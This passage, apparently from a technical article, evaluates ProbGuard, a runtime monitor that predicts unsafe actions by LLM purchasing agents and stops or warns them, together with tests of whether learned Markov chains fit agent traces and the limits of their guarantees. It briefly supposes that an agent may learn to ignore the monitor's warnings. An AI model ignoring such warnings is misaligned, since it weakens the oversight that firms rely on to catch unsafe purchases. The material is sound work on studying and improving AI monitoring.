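| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
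| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings seem the best compromise. They cut unsafe runs by about two-thirds, while the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. With the strictest stopping rule, 87% of runs were safe but incomplete, and a Seller that abandoned so many purchases would be of little use.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation, depending on the scenario. The longest average, 38.66 seconds, came at θ = 0.7, where it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. The results at 0.3 are more meaningful, because a monitor that always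 raises an alarm would also give early warnings.

The method seems to rely heavily on the expert's statements. Cho and colleagues rebuilt ProbGuard for five sets of agent traces that had no such statements, and used the last activity as the state. Even with the best of 20 configurations for each set, ProbGuard's average AUC for predicting failure was 0.64, compared with 0.82 for their own method. The comparison doesn't show how well ProbGuard would do with good statements, but it suggests that they shouldn't be left out. For a purchase, the statements could be based on the protocol.

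### Testing whether the chain fits

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, a program from April 2026 that learns a Markov chain from agents' traces and then tests whether the chain describes them well. It works in four steps:

1. It describes each recorded step by features such as the type of tool, an error code or whether the step is a retry, and groups similar steps into states. No expert has to define the states.
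2. It counts and smooths the transitions, including those to two final states, success and failure.
3. It applies two tests. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares how many steps successful runs take in the chain and in the traces. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, compares the chain with a second-order one, in which the next step depends on the last two states. TraceToChain accepts the chain only if it passes both.
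4. It calculates how uncertain each probability is, so that a state with few observations gets a wide interval.

The main experiment generated 400 traces for each of seven agent frameworks, using half to fit a chain and the other half to test it. All seven chains passed. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was never more than 5.3 percentage points off.

This experiment is weak evidence that an agent's next step depends only on its current state. The frameworks are named after real ones, such as ReAct and AutoGPT, but the researchers generated the traces from Markov chains they had built, with some noise added. The next step in a Markov chain depends only on the current state by definition, so the experiment shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when there is one. The paper acknowledges this and leaves tests on real agents' traces to future work.

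The tests can also miss a chain's errors. The researchers created 15 sets of traces in which the next step depended on the last two states. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test accepted the simpler chain for all 15, because a chain can correctly predict when runs succeed even if it ignores relevant history. Similarly, the purchase chain with a single "accepted" state gives the right overall risk but the wrong risk for each group.

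AIC rejected all 15, but it only tests for dependence one step further back. In a purchase with several rounds of quotes, whether the Buyer pays might depend on the first price it saw, many messages earlier. AIC also tends to select the simpler chain when data are scarce, because it penalises every extra parameter. With five states, the first-order chain has 30 free probabilities and the second-order one has 150. AIC selects the second-order chain only if it raises the log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model predicts the data, by more than 120. With a small log, the increase may be less than that even if the agent's history clearly matters.

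Evidence from real agents is mixed on whether knowing more than the previous step helps predict the next one. In Cho and colleagues' traces of SWE-agent, knowing the previous step left 1.06 bits of uncertainty about the next one, knowing the previous two left 0.80, and knowing the previous three left 0.79. In another set of programming traces, the second step reduced the uncertainty less, from 0.63 to 0.55 bits. *Taxi* also found little benefit from a second step. When Cho and colleagues predicted failures, using two steps instead of one lowered their average AUC by 0.021.

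A chain with well-chosen states may therefore be good enough for a rough forecast. Before relying on it, the designer should compare its predictions with what happened in new runs, separately for each state and for different ways of reaching it. For the purchase chain, comparing Buyers that had a quote with those that didn't would have revealed the error.

### What the guarantees cover

ProbGuard's guarantee limits only the error from having too few traces. As Wang, Poskitt and colleagues note, it doesn't cover error from states that leave out something important. A chain with a single "accepted" state would still give the wrong risk for each group of Buyers, even with data from a million purchases.

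Another limitation of the guarantee, shared by the 299-run rule, is that it applies only to the conditions under which the traces were collected. By default, ProbGuard's learning procedure selects every test input with equal probability, though a designer who knows how often each input occurs in practice can use those frequencies instead. If pushy Buyers send only 1% of test requests but 20% of real ones, more testing with the same mix will give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

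The monitor can also change the behaviour it predicts. ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and doesn't update it afterwards. Once ProbGuard starts adding warnings to the prompt, the agent may act differently from the one in the recorded traces. The chain then overestimates the remaining risk if the warnings work, and may underestimate it if the agent learns to ignore them over a long conversation. To measure the violation rate of the monitored system, the designer has to run the agent and the monitor together and count the violations again.

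An estimate is therefore useful only with a record of the dates, model version, prompt, tools, monitor settings and mix of users. If one of these changes, a firm can keep the old figure as a first guess, but it needs new runs before claiming the same limit. Until then, it could restrict the agent to small purchases or have a person confirm each accept.
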